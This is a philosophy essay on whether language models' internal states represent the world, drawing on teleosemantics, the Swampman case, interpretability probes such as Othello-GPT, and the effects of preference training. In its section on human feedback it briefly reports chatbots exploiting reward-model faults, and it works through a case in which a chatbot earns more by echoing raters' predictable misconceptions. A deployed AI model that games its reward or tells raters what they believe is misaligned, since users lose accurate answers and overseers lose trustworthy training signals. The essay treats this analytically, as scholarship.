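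Consciousness makes the problem worse. If what someone experiences depends only on the present state of their body, and Davidson was having a sensation of red when the lightning struck, then Swampman has one too. Presumably it then seems to him that he is seeing something red, and this state is about something even though he has no history. Dretske denied that Swampman would be conscious, but that is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of content.

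Dretske tried to weaken the intuition with another example. A storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle on its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. We would want to say that the gauge is broken, but nobody designed it to measure fuel, so it hasn't failed to do anything. The example shows that we can be too quick to see functions in things that look designed. But Swampman is more like a car whose gauge works, and a driver could rely on that gauge to avoid running out of fuel, wherever it came from.

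### Is history part of what representation is?

In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Millikan argues that Swampman doesn't belong to the same scientific kind as we do. A student can learn about frogs in general by dissecting one, because frogs get copies of their genes from common ancestors and selection removes most of the harmful changes. We could also learn about Davidson by examining Swampman, but that would be because they have the same physical structure. There is no single reason why Swampman should be like the rest of us, so Millikan concludes that human psychology doesn't apply to him. She also thinks that he can't use his brain correctly or incorrectly, since thinking isn't its function.

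This doesn't settle whether he represents anything. Bees aren't human either, and they can tell each other where to find nectar.

Her other argument is better. Suppose Swampman sees Elise, the sister of Davidson's wife, in the garden. He takes her for the wife and never finds out otherwise. If he is wrong, something must make his thought about the wife rather than Elise. His history can't, because he has none. His responses in other situations don't clearly settle it either, because he wouldn't recognise the wife in a good disguise and would be fooled by a lookalike. We could count only normal situations, but Swampman has only just come into existence, so it is unclear what would be normal for him.

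This is the problem of the frog and the pellet again, and it gives teleosemantics a good reason to appeal to history that doesn't depend on intuitions about Swampman. But it doesn't show that history is enough, since the frog's history still leaves several answers open. The argument is also less convincing for simple thoughts. If Swampman tries to get dry by climbing onto a bank that turns out to be soaked, it seems easy to say what he got wrong.

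Papineau compares representation with water. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but isn't H₂O, but this doesn't refute the claim that water is H₂O, because the liquid wouldn't be water. He thinks science can similarly discover that all systems with representations share a history of selection, in which case Swampman would only resemble such a system. He admits that the theory would be false if a Swampman really existed, because these systems would then no longer all share that history. According to *What really lives in the swamp* (2025), many philosophers think that appealing to scientific kinds in this way settles the matter.

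Peter Schulte disagrees. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 per cent of the Earth, but being H₂O is what makes it water, because its molecular structure explains why it freezes and boils as it does. By that standard, the essence of representation should explain how systems with representations behave. Their present structure explains that behaviour, and Swampman has the same structure as Davidson.

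Papineau replied that an essence only has to explain why certain properties tend to occur together, not why each individual has them. For example, swallows, bats and dragonflies all have keen senses and can swoop after insects. They evolved separately, and they are alike because selection favoured similar traits in each. Representation also evolved many times, and selection explains why the same abilities tend to occur together in animals that have it: recognising the same thing in different conditions, building complex representations out of simpler ones, and improving with experience.

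That may well be the right explanation, but it doesn't follow that each individual needs the history. If scientists made a bat out of chemicals and it hunted moths like any other bat, it would be strange to deny that it was a flying insect-eater.

Rosa Cao adds that a history requirement fits poorly with the work of psychologists and neuroscientists, who freely posit representations. Papineau thinks that scientists can't in practice work out how a brain operates without considering what its parts are for, which leads them back to selection. That is probably true, but he accepts that the point is only practical. It concerns how we find out what a state represents, while Schulte asked what makes the state represent it.

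### Theories that need less history

One way to soften the verdict on Swampman is to say that his states can soon acquire content. Davidson wrote in a footnote that he wasn't denying that an artificial or accidental object could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, defends a version of teleosemantics on which Swampman's states soon acquire content, because there is soon a reason why they persist, and this gives them functions. Shea's theory allows something similar, since Swampman's behaviour starts helping him to stay alive almost at once.

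This makes the verdict much easier to accept, though it is still odd that Swampman might see nothing at noon and see the bank at 12:01, with no change he could notice.

Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* drops the requirement of ancestry. Demski thinks that a state means what it has been optimised to reflect, and that we can say this of Swampman's thoughts because the hypothesis that they were optimised explains them so well, just as the desire to win explains a grandmaster's moves. James Diacoumis objects that this is no longer teleosemantics, since on that theory a state gets its content from actual optimisation.

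A problem with Demski's view is that he has to accept that drifting gas means something when it happens to form the shape "1+1=2", as it will at some point in a large enough universe. One could avoid this by requiring a producer and a consumer, which Swampman's brain contains and a cloud of gas doesn't. But then content would depend on present structure, and optimisation would no longer be needed.

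*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a different source of functions for machines. If people design, deploy or use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, regardless of what it was trained for. A part inside the chatbot has the function of doing whatever it does that helps answer them, even if the developers don't know about the part. For example, ancient Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but the minerals still had the function of forming the plates.

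This theory can explain mistakes, because a part can fail to do its job. But it can't explain human thought that way, since the intentions it relies on already have content. So even if the theory is right about chatbots, their content depends on ours, which Tom could easily accept.

### The same weights three times

Suppose that training selected some state in Mara's chatbot for carrying information about coconuts. Whether training on text can do this is a separate question. An engineer then copies the weights onto another computer. Meanwhile, a faulty machine fills a third computer's memory with random numbers, which happen to match the chatbot's weights exactly. If the model has a billion weights of 16 bits each, the probability of this is

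2^(−16,000,000,000) ≈ 10^(−4,800,000,000)

This will never happen, but the case is cleaner than Swampman's because nobody doubts that two files can be identical. If someone mixed up the computers, no test of the files would show which was which. Most of these theories were made for animals, but we can still work out roughly what they imply about whether the state is about coconuts:

| Theory | Trained model | Exact copy | Same weights by chance |
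|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | yes | yes | no |
| Papineau | yes | yes | no |
| Dretske | yes | unclear | no |
| Neander | only if training counts as selection | only if training counts as selection | no |
| Shea | yes | yes | not at first |
| Demski | yes | yes | yes |
| Functions from people's intentions | if people use it for a suitable task | if people use it for a suitable task | if people use it for a suitable task |

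Unlike Swampman, the copy resembles the original because the engineer copied it, and the original has those weights because of its training. Hearts also get their functions through copying, since each animal's heart develops from copied genes. Dretske's case is less clear because the learning that recruited the state happened in the original, and he doesn't say whether a copy can inherit that history.

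The chance-made model may be worse off than Swampman, who starts learning as soon as he opens his eyes. Many chatbots run on weights that stay fixed during a conversation. If the chance-made model works like that, it could talk to Mara for years without acquiring the history that Swampman gets in his first few minutes.

But suppose an engineer finds the random file, tests it, and keeps it because it gives good answers about coconuts. Its weights now persist because of what they do, which on a broad enough view is selection. So the model might gain content when the engineer decides to keep it, even though nothing inside it changes. It is hard to believe that this decision could matter so much to what the model's states are about. Someone who finds it easy to believe that history makes this difference for the random file should find it easy to believe for Swampman too.

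### Is the history requirement ad hoc?

Philosophers proposed the history requirement in the 1980s to explain how a frog or a person can be wrong, not to exclude language models. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, described this explanation of error as its advantage over rival theories. The requirement doesn't obviously exclude language models either, since Coelho Mollo and Millière use it to argue that some of them have states about the world.

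The theory also gives plausible results for most real people and animals. It implies that the woman who lost her sight, touch and movement at sixty still understands "apple", because her past learning still helps determine what she means by the word. Thoughts about quarks are harder to explain, because quarks are everywhere and so can't have made the difference between success and failure for anyone's ancestors. The theory has to explain such thoughts through learning or as combinations of simpler concepts, and nobody has yet shown in detail how to do this.

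The history requirement is clear for hearts but much less clear for thoughts. Its defenders disagree about whether learning is itself a form of selection or only inherits functions from evolution, and even about what a frog's state represents. So a critic who says that language models lack the right history needs to say which version of the requirement they fail.

The history requirement explains why the frog has the state and, on most versions, why snapping at a pellet is a mistake. It doesn't explain what the frog will do next, because an identical frog with no history would do the same.

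This is why Swampman is an awkward case. He seems to have everything he needs if content is meant to explain when behaviour succeeds, but if it is also meant to explain what counts as a mistake, it is reasonable to appeal to history, and less surprising that a man with no past lacks something. A trained language model does have a past, so anyone who uses the history requirement against it has to show that training is the wrong kind of history.

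## A model trained only to predict text

The sceptic's claim that training is the wrong kind of history for understanding is most likely to hold for a model that has only been pretrained. Such a model has learned only to predict the next token, and nobody has rated its answers or corrected its factual errors.

Suppose this model has a state that becomes active whenever a text is about coconuts. If training selected that state only for tracking the word "coconut" and the words that tend to appear near it, then under the history requirement the state is about words, and Tom is right about this model.

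### What pretraining rewards

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that pretraining gives a model's states functions that concern text, not the world, because predicting words is a task about text. He has since modified his view. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the problem by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A pretrained model completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This is now false, but it is still the most likely continuation because most people would write the same. The model has succeeded at the only task it was trained to do, and more training on what people write that month wouldn't correct its answer.

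Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, reaches a sceptical conclusion with a different argument, which is that a system understands language only if the meanings of its states help explain how it works. Carrying information about meaning isn't enough, because the states could do that just by reflecting how people place words.

Titus discusses a famous experiment in which people read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. They tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia found in 2017 that three kinds of word vectors give the same wrong answer, if their answer is taken to be the phrase whose vector is closer to the description's. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", which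 is enough to explain the result without supposing that anything in the system tracks feminists.

This explanation is convincing for word vectors, which depend only on which words occur near each other. It is harder to assess for a large language model, because "statistics" is such a broad term. If it means which words tend to occur together, the model probably uses more than that. If it means any regularity in text, a model that tracks statistics may also be tracking coconuts, since some of the regularities exist because of what coconuts are like. Titus takes seriously the possibility that learning to predict makes a model sensitive to meaning, but thinks nobody has shown this yet.

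*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that pretrained models represent only co-occurrence statistics, but adds that a system may be able to understand without having states about the world. If so, Tom can't infer that a model understands nothing from the premise that nothing in it is about coconuts.

### What a word vector is about

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies a theory like Millikan's to a particular algorithm for producing word vectors. The best-known algorithm of this kind, Word2Vec (2013), gives each word a single vector and adjusts the vectors until they predict nearby words well. Mallory concludes that word vectors represent facts about the contexts in which words appear.

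We can see roughly why by following the same three steps as for the frog. The consumer of the vector for "coconut" is the part of the network that turns it into probabilities for neighbouring words. Its behaviour is to give "milk" and "palm" high probabilities. Training selected for good predictions, and this behaviour produces them only if "coconut" does occur near "milk" and "palm". The vector therefore represents a fact about the word's surroundings. It can also misrepresent where people use "coconut", for example if a fault in training left it close to the vector for "telegraph".

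Mallory takes these vectors to be what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe how things are and direct what to do about it. The frog's state also does both, describing where the fly is and directing the tongue there. Mallory also argues that changes from one vector to another correspond to changes in what they represent. In many sets of word vectors, for example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". On Mallory's account, this step would represent a difference in the contexts of the words, not a difference between kings and queens.

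This result supports the sceptic better than the vague claim that a model's states mean nothing. Word2Vec's vectors meet the history requirement and have a definite content, which is about text. But Word2Vec does very little between looking up a vector and making a prediction. A language model has many layers between those steps, so some of its parts could have functions of their own.

### How tracking the world could help prediction

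Every part that evolution selected in an animal has the same ultimate function, to help the animal leave offspring. A heart does this by pumping blood, which is its proximate function. Similarly, training rewards every part of a network for improving prediction, and one part might do this by tracking grammar while another tracks coconuts.

Suppose a model is learning to predict kitchen diaries. Half the coconuts in them are fresh and half are dry. Diarists hear sloshing in 90 per cent of the fresh ones and 10 per cent of the dry ones. Later they cut the coconuts open, and call 80 per cent of the fresh ones sweet but only 20 per cent of the dry ones. If the earlier text affects the next word only through the state of the coconut, s, then the best prediction is

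P(next word | text) = Σₛ P(next word | s) × P(s | text)

After a report of sloshing, the probability that the coconut is fresh is 0.9, so the probability of "sweet" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. After a report of silence, the probability of "sweet" is 0.26. A model could get the same numbers by storing a separate prediction for every combination of clues, but twenty yes-or-no clues have about a million combinations. Keeping track of how likely the coconut is to be fresh takes much less storage.

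Real networks sometimes learn to do this. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study by Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on strings produced by processes with hidden states. The networks' internal states came to reflect the probabilities of the hidden states, even when those probabilities formed a complicated fractal pattern. The internal states also contained information about later tokens as well as the next one.

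A sceptic can reply that the network still calculates the probability of a hidden state from text. That is true, but what a calculation is about depends on what it is for. Mara calculates from a sound when she decides that her coconut is dry, and we don't conclude that her thought is about the sound.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. On each turn, a player must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between a new disc and another of their own, and then flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3 D3, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, although there are far too many possible positions for it to have memorised them all.

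Researchers have to find out separately whether a state inside such a model carries information about the board, whether the model uses that information, and whether training kept the state because of that use.

A state carries information about a square if knowing the state changes the probability that the square is, for example, black. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal states, like the one Wu and colleagues used. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Li and colleagues' probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

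A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. Othello-GPT might only store the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from the list. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations while the model is running and check whether its predictions change to match.

For example, suppose Black opens with F5, which turns the white disc on E5 black. White then has three legal replies. If the disc on E5 had stayed white, different moves would be legal:

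| Position | Legal replies for White |
|---|---|
| After F5, with E5 black | D6, F4, F6 |
| The same, but with E5 white | C5, D6, E3, F4, G5 |

Suppose we edit the model's internal state so that the probe decodes E5 as white instead of black. If the model uses this state to predict moves, it should then give F6 a lower probability and C5, E3 and G5 higher ones. No legal game can reach the edited position, so the model can't have learned what to predict there by copying an example. Li and colleagues made such edits, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that the predictions changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could reach it.

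In 2024, however, Lin and colleagues found evidence that some of Othello-GPT's success depends on a collection of local rules alongside a model of the board. One such rule might be that if Black has just played F5, and E5 was white and D5 black, then E5 is now black. The importance of this finding depends on what the rules do. If they help work out the position, they are just how the model updates its board, and a person learning Othello might do the same. If they go straight from a pattern of moves to a prediction, then the model predicts moves partly without using a board.

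Vafa and colleagues, also in 2024, proposed a way to check how coherent such an internal model is. When different sequences of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, the same continuations are legal. A model that keeps track of the position should therefore treat those sequences alike. They found that models that did well on the usual tests varied in how coherent their internal models were.

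Still, Othello-GPT has states that carry information about the board and affect its moves. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on text can produce only a record of which tokens occur together, but much weaker evidence that these states are about discs on a board. The list of moves determines the position completely, so any state that tracks one tracks the other. A program could even generate the lists without any disc or board. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves note that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, in that they allow some sequences of moves and forbid others.

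### Models trained on ordinary text

Ordinary text describes the world but doesn't completely determine what it is like. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of places and events. Using probes trained on the resulting activations, they could predict roughly where the places are and when the events happened. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, this worked for different kinds of things, such as cities and landmarks, and didn't depend much on the wording of the prompt.

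Chen and colleagues then tested whether two other pretrained models use such information. When a prompt mentioned a city such as Tokyo, the researchers pushed the activations further from those the probe associated with the city's real latitude and longitude. This made the models much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations closer helped only slightly, perhaps because they were nearly right already.

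In a study by Merullo and colleagues, a model answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector to its activations. The researchers took the vector that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it when the model would otherwise have produced "China". This made "Beijing" more likely. The same vector worked for many other countries, but it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

More recent methods can follow several steps at once. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's chatbots, gets from a question to an answer. They found that it combined separately stored facts, chose rhyming words before writing the lines that led to them, and used many of the same internal features for a concept in English, French and Chinese. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions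 about them in ordinary language. These methods show much more of what a model is doing than the Othello probes did. But Claude 3.5 Haiku was fine-tuned after pretraining, so we can't be sure that prediction alone produced everything the researchers found.

These findings mean that the first two tests are now routine. They don't rule out Titus's explanation, because an internal map of cities might work by reflecting how people write about cities. Titus accepts that interventions are a promising kind of evidence, but thinks researchers must also show that meaning explains a model's workings better than word statistics do. Titus objects to a study of an older model, BERT, because the researchers had fine-tuned it on labelled sentences to detect the structures they later found.

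### When a model exploits a match

Williams suggests how to tell the two explanations apart. A model's states don't represent something outside the model just because their structures match, since such matches are easy to find, as Newman pointed out. The model also has to exploit the match, which has two requirements.

First, the relations between the states must affect what the model does. The colours of neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Merullo and colleagues' result is some evidence that language models respond to certain relations between vectors.

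Second, the match must help explain why the system succeeds, a requirement that Søgaard also takes from Shea. Whether it does depends on what counts as success. Williams follows Shea in looking at what training reinforced, so a purely pretrained model succeeds when it gives likely continuations, true or not. The model's states could still be about more than words. To predict text written in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, for example, a model might start from a country's real capital and move from there to a plausible mistake. It would then be using a representation of the facts to predict a false statement.

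Williams proposes a test that uses cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, Canberra is the capital of Australia, but people probably mention Sydney with Australia more often. Researchers could adjust a layer of the model to more closely match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words. If the first adjustment improves the model's text predictions more, the model relies on a step that tracks real capitals, and if the second does, it relies on word statistics.

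Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, but they measured whether the models' answers were true, not how well the models predicted text. They also changed only the match with real geography and didn't compare it with a match to word statistics. So their results show that the models use something that corresponds to real places, but not which correspondence explains the models' success.

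### Why training kept a state

The third test concerns the past. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, propose an audit that keeps it apart from the other two. The auditor first states what the system's symbols should mean and what counts as success. Among other things, the audit then measures how accurate the system is, how well it handles new combinations of words, and how much a chosen mechanism contributes to its success:

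effect = P(success | mechanism on) − P(success | mechanism off)

The final question is whether training kept the mechanism because of this contribution. The answer can be "certified", "failed" or "uncertified", and "uncertified" means only that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

Whether a part of a model is useful now is a separate question from whether training kept it for what it does. A part might be useful now although training kept it for some other reason. Training might also have kept a part for what it does, even though switching it off makes no difference because another part takes over.

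Quigley and Maynard applied the audit to Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News. They tested whether the vectors ranked pairs of words by relatedness in the same order as people did. The rankings matched in 78.7 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers shuffled the vectors at random among the words, the match fell to 49.5 per cent, an effect of 29.2 percentage points. Removing the ten directions along which the vectors varied most lowered it only to 74.3 per cent. How much a mechanism seems to contribute therefore depends a lot on how researchers disable it.

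The audit was right not to certify the history of these vectors. Training rewarded accurate prediction of nearby words, not agreement with people's judgments about which words are related. Vectors that predict well may match those judgments only because the same knowledge of language shapes both what people write and how they rate words.

Their other system was a small network that learned through rewards, not text prediction, to follow commands on a 10-by-10 plane. RED stood for a landmark at (8, 8) and NORTH for one step up, so RED NORTH meant (8, 9). Two colours and four directions made eight commands. The researchers held back two of them, BLUE EAST and RED WEST, during training, and counted the network as successful if it came within 0.5 of the target.

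The network succeeded on seven of the eight commands but missed the target for RED WEST by 0.58. Adding its separate outputs for RED and WEST gives a result only 0.115 from the target, so it had learned both words well but didn't combine them properly in a command it had never seen. When the researchers stopped it from processing the second word, it failed on all seven commands it had previously got right, an effect of 0.875.

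Quigley and Maynard also left this history uncertified, because they had only intervened on the finished network. They suggest retraining it with a reward that ignores the direction word, but they didn't do so. It is also unclear whether training kept the mechanism because it got the network within 0.5 of the target, which earned a bonus, or because it got the network closer, which was also rewarded. But the doubt here seems small. The reward depended on where the target was, which depended on the direction, so training favoured going the right way in either case. The lack of certification is much more serious for the word vectors, where training rewarded something different from what the audit measured.

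Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying. Even if that's right, training may not count as selection, because the usual algorithm calculates each change to the weights instead of trying out variants and keeping some. Quigley and Maynard don't rule out that training is selection, but they think anyone who says it is must explain what the variants are and how a useful effect helps one of them survive.

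### What training checkpoints could show

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. With enough of them, researchers could see when a state first carried some information, when the model began to use that information, and what happened to it afterwards.

Suppose probes can read the board state from an early checkpoint of Othello-GPT, but editing that state doesn't affect the model's moves until much later in training. At first, the information would be a by-product. Suppose the connections from this state to the output then grow stronger, and the model makes fewer errors, mainly in positions where predicting the next move requires knowing the board. That would be good evidence that training kept the state because it was useful. Researchers could also continue training from a checkpoint twice, once on normal games and once on lists of moves where the next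 move no longer depends on the position. If the state survived only with normal games, its usefulness probably explains why it lasted. If it survived in both, the result would be unclear, since something other than its usefulness might be preserving it.

Even this wouldn't show that the state is about the board rather than the list, because a list without mistakes always matches the board. But suppose a player puts a disc on C4 and someone writes down C5. The later moves follow from the real position, and some of them would be illegal if C5 were correct. A model whose board state followed the list would predict these moves badly. It would do better if the state switched to the real position once the later moves made a mistake likely. Researchers could train a model on lists with known mistakes and examine its checkpoints. If training strengthened a state because it followed the real game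 where the list was wrong, then training selected that state for tracking the game.

Ordinary text contains plenty of mistakes, lies and jokes, and they often conflict with other things people write. Many people may write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but reports about parliament and embassies fit Canberra. A model whose states track the true capital can predict those reports better. So there is good reason to expect pretraining to select some states because they track the world, although the experiments so far don't prove that it has. But if everyone makes the same mistake and nothing else they write reveals it, as in the Kraków example, prediction can't favour the truth.

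*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* questions whether researchers need this kind of evidence. They usually attribute contents to a model's states to predict and correct its failures. For that purpose, it matters what a state contributes to the tasks people use the model for today, regardless of why training preserved it. This seems to describe what researchers want accurately. But if people's uses of a model determine the content of its states, what a pretrained model's states are about could change when someone starts using it to answer questions.

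### The history of the words

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod thinks that a model's output can be meaningful even if its internal states lack the right history, because the words themselves have the right history. In Millikan's theory of language, a word has a lineage, much as a heart does. People kept reproducing the word "coconut" because using it to refer to coconuts was useful to both speakers and hearers. Someone who uses the word today continues this lineage, and needn't have any particular intention for the word to keep its function. An ant that happens to trace the word in the sand doesn't continue the lineage, because earlier uses of the word don't explain the ant's path. But earlier uses do help explain why a language model writes "coconut", since the model learned from a record of them.

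*LLMs and meaning (again)*, a blog post replying to Grindrod, objects that this should also apply to much simpler programs, such as a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the word before it. Grindrod answers that a bigram model captures only a few rudimentary facts about why people use a word, while a language model has learned the hidden factors behind that use, which may include the word's meaning. The blog post replies that we can't tell from a model's output whether its hidden states represent meanings, and that its strange errors suggest they don't.

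Probes and interventions can reveal more than the output does, so the blog post understates what we can find out. But Grindrod's answer also gives up the main advantage of the approach. If a word's meaning comes from its lineage, it shouldn't matter how much the program has learned about the reasons for using it. It would be simpler to accept that "coconut" means coconut in a bigram model's output too, just as it does on a photocopy. The two programs would still differ enough, because the bigram model's words would often fail to form a sensible sentence.

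## A chatbot after human feedback and reinforcement learning

If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone wrote about it, a pretrained model would succeed at its task by answering "Warsaw". In the further training that Mara's chatbot received, the same answer could count as a failure, because a rater who had heard the news would mark it wrong. This suggests a reply to Tom that doesn't depend on what text prediction can achieve. If training rewarded the chatbot for being right about the world, some of its internal states may have acquired the function of keeping track of the world.

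### Two sources of reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it does more of whatever earned a high score. For chatbots, the scores come mainly from people's ratings or from automatic checks.

Learning from people's ratings has three stages, which Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out with their formulas. First, people compare several answers to the same prompt and rank them. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and for each pair of answers its training reduces the penalty

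−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Suppose the raters preferred the reply that Mara's coconut is probably dry to a reply that it is probably fine. If the reward model scores the two replies 1.5 and −0.5, it gives the raters' choice a probability of 0.88, and the penalty is about 0.13. If it has the scores the wrong way round, the penalty is about 2.13.

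In the last stage, developers adjust the chatbot to maximise the average of

r(prompt, answer) − β × KL

KL measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from what they were before this stage, and β sets how strongly that change is penalised. Without this second term, the chatbot could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses no reward model and directly makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

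In the three-stage version, a reward model scores the chatbot by predicting what raters would like. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). He added that developers can't run this training for long, because the chatbot soon learns to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's faults.

An automatic check doesn't need a person to judge each answer. A program can compare the result of a calculation with the known result, check a proof line by line, or run a model's code against a set of tests. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and trained R1-Zero with automatic rewards alone. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

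Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that even when people give feedback, the model still learns to predict which tokens are most likely to follow a question in its dataset. That is a fair description of training on sample answers, but not of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, perhaps one that nobody has written before, and gets a score for the whole answer, so there are no target tokens in a dataset for it to predict.

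### From accurate answers to states about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière first circulated their argument in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and published it in February 2026. In a later post they describe the appeal to fine-tuning as their most straightforward argument that some models have the right kind of history. It has five steps:

1. Whether an answer is factually accurate depends on how the world is.
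2. Fine-tuning makes accurate answers more likely.
3. It does so by strengthening internal states that help to produce accurate answers, and these states help because they carry information about the world.
4. If learning kept a state because it carried information about something, the state has the function of carrying that information.
5. So some of the chatbot's states have the function of carrying information about the world.

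The states also need an informational link to the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text written by people provides one. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on the same kind of link.

They illustrate the argument with a simplified case in which judges compare pairs of answers and always choose the more truthful one, ignoring style. Developers then use direct preference optimisation to make the chatbot's answers more like the ones the judges chose. A chatbot trained this way could still make many mistakes, because its states could have a function they sometimes fail to perform.

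The conclusion applies only to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy. It also concerns content rather than understanding, so Tom could accept all five steps and still deny that the chatbot understood Mara's question.

Real raters often judge more than accuracy. According to the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on this kind of training, developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that helpfulness also depends on the world, since advice about a coconut helps Mara only if it is right about coconuts. But a rater who sees the advice for half a minute will never find out whether it helped her.

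Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a model has content, because pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states.

This is a good answer, but Grindrod's point raises another problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) models fine-tuning as learning which of a pretrained model's existing circuits to use for which request. Given a maths problem, the model might use a circuit that works carefully and backtracks often, or one that goes directly to a tidy solution. If this is roughly right, fine-tuning didn't build the state that carries information about coconuts.

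That alone doesn't refute the argument, since selection can give new functions to things that already exist. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly. But it does make the third step harder to establish. Fine-tuning might have strengthened the state that tracks coconuts, which would give that state a new function. Or it might have changed only the chatbot's manner, say by making it less likely to answer a question with more questions, in which case the state would gain no new function.

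Coelho Mollo and Millière also discuss a model that has only been pretrained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned chatbot. They conclude that any states that get their content from fine-tuning in the chatbot would lack that content in the pretrained model. This conclusion is hard to accept, like the verdict on Swampman. It also means that nobody could confirm the five steps just by studying a finished chatbot.

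### When raters are wrong

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. His owner had taught him by rewarding correct answers with food. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually got the answer right only if he could see someone who knew it. People relaxed very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps, and the rewards meant to teach him arithmetic had taught him to watch for this and stop.

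*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes a similar objection about chatbots, arguing that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings. Raters can reward only what they believe is true. So the second step of the argument should be that fine-tuning makes answers more likely if raters believe them. It is then unclear why the resulting states should be about coconuts rather than about what people think of coconuts.

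Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and earns a point for each answer the raters approve, but the raters are mistaken about 10 of the questions. If its answers depend on a state that tracks the truth, it earns 90 points, and if they depend on a state that tracks the raters' opinion, it earns 100. If an automatic checker that is always right awards the points instead, tracking the truth earns 100 and tracking the raters' opinion earns 90.

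Suppose the checker has a fault that makes it wrong about 4 questions, none of them among the raters' 10. The best state is then one that tracks the checker's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

| Source of the points | State tracks the truth | State tracks the raters' opinion | State tracks the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, wrong about 10 | 90 | 100 | 86 |
| Perfect checker | 100 | 90 | 96 |
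| Faulty checker, wrong about 4 others | 96 | 86 | 100 |

In every row of the table, the most rewarding state is the one that tracks whatever awards the points. This seems to support the human-beliefs objection when the points come from ratings, and Coelho Mollo and Millière when they come from a perfect checker. But the table assumes that the chatbot can predict the mistakes.

If the raters' 10 mistakes are random slips, they can't be predicted from the questions. A chatbot that always tells the truth would then average 90 points, and no strategy does better. If it gave false answers to 10 questions to try to match the slips, it would average 82 points, 81 from its 90 true answers and 1 from the false ones. Random mistakes therefore make the rewards noisier, but truthful answers still earn the most on average.

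But a chatbot can learn to predict common misconceptions. If 4 of the raters' 10 mistakes are predictable, following the raters on those 4 raises the expected score from 90 to 94. The penalty for moving away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour might cancel this gain of 0.04 points per answer. However, pretraining has already exposed the model to people's misconceptions, so it may not have to change its behaviour much to repeat them.

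Even when the raters' mistakes are all predictable, the chatbot's states need not be about opinions. It could earn all 100 points with two internal parts, one that tracks the truth and another that reverses the answer on the 10 questions the raters get wrong. It would earn 90 points without the reversing part, but only about 50 without the truth-tracking part, because it would have to guess on every question and reversing a guess only gives another guess. Training would therefore strongly favor keeping the part that tracks the truth, even though every point came from the raters' opinion.

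This part has to be right even about the 10 questions on which the raters are wrong. If it followed their opinion on those questions, the second part would reverse its answers and the chatbot would lose 10 points. So its usefulness doesn't come only from the truth usually matching what the raters think.

Alternatively, the chatbot could have a single state that stores the raters' opinion, in which case the human-beliefs objection would be correct. The rewards are the same either way, so we can't tell what a state is about just from who gave them. We would have to look inside the model, as with Williams's test for real capitals.

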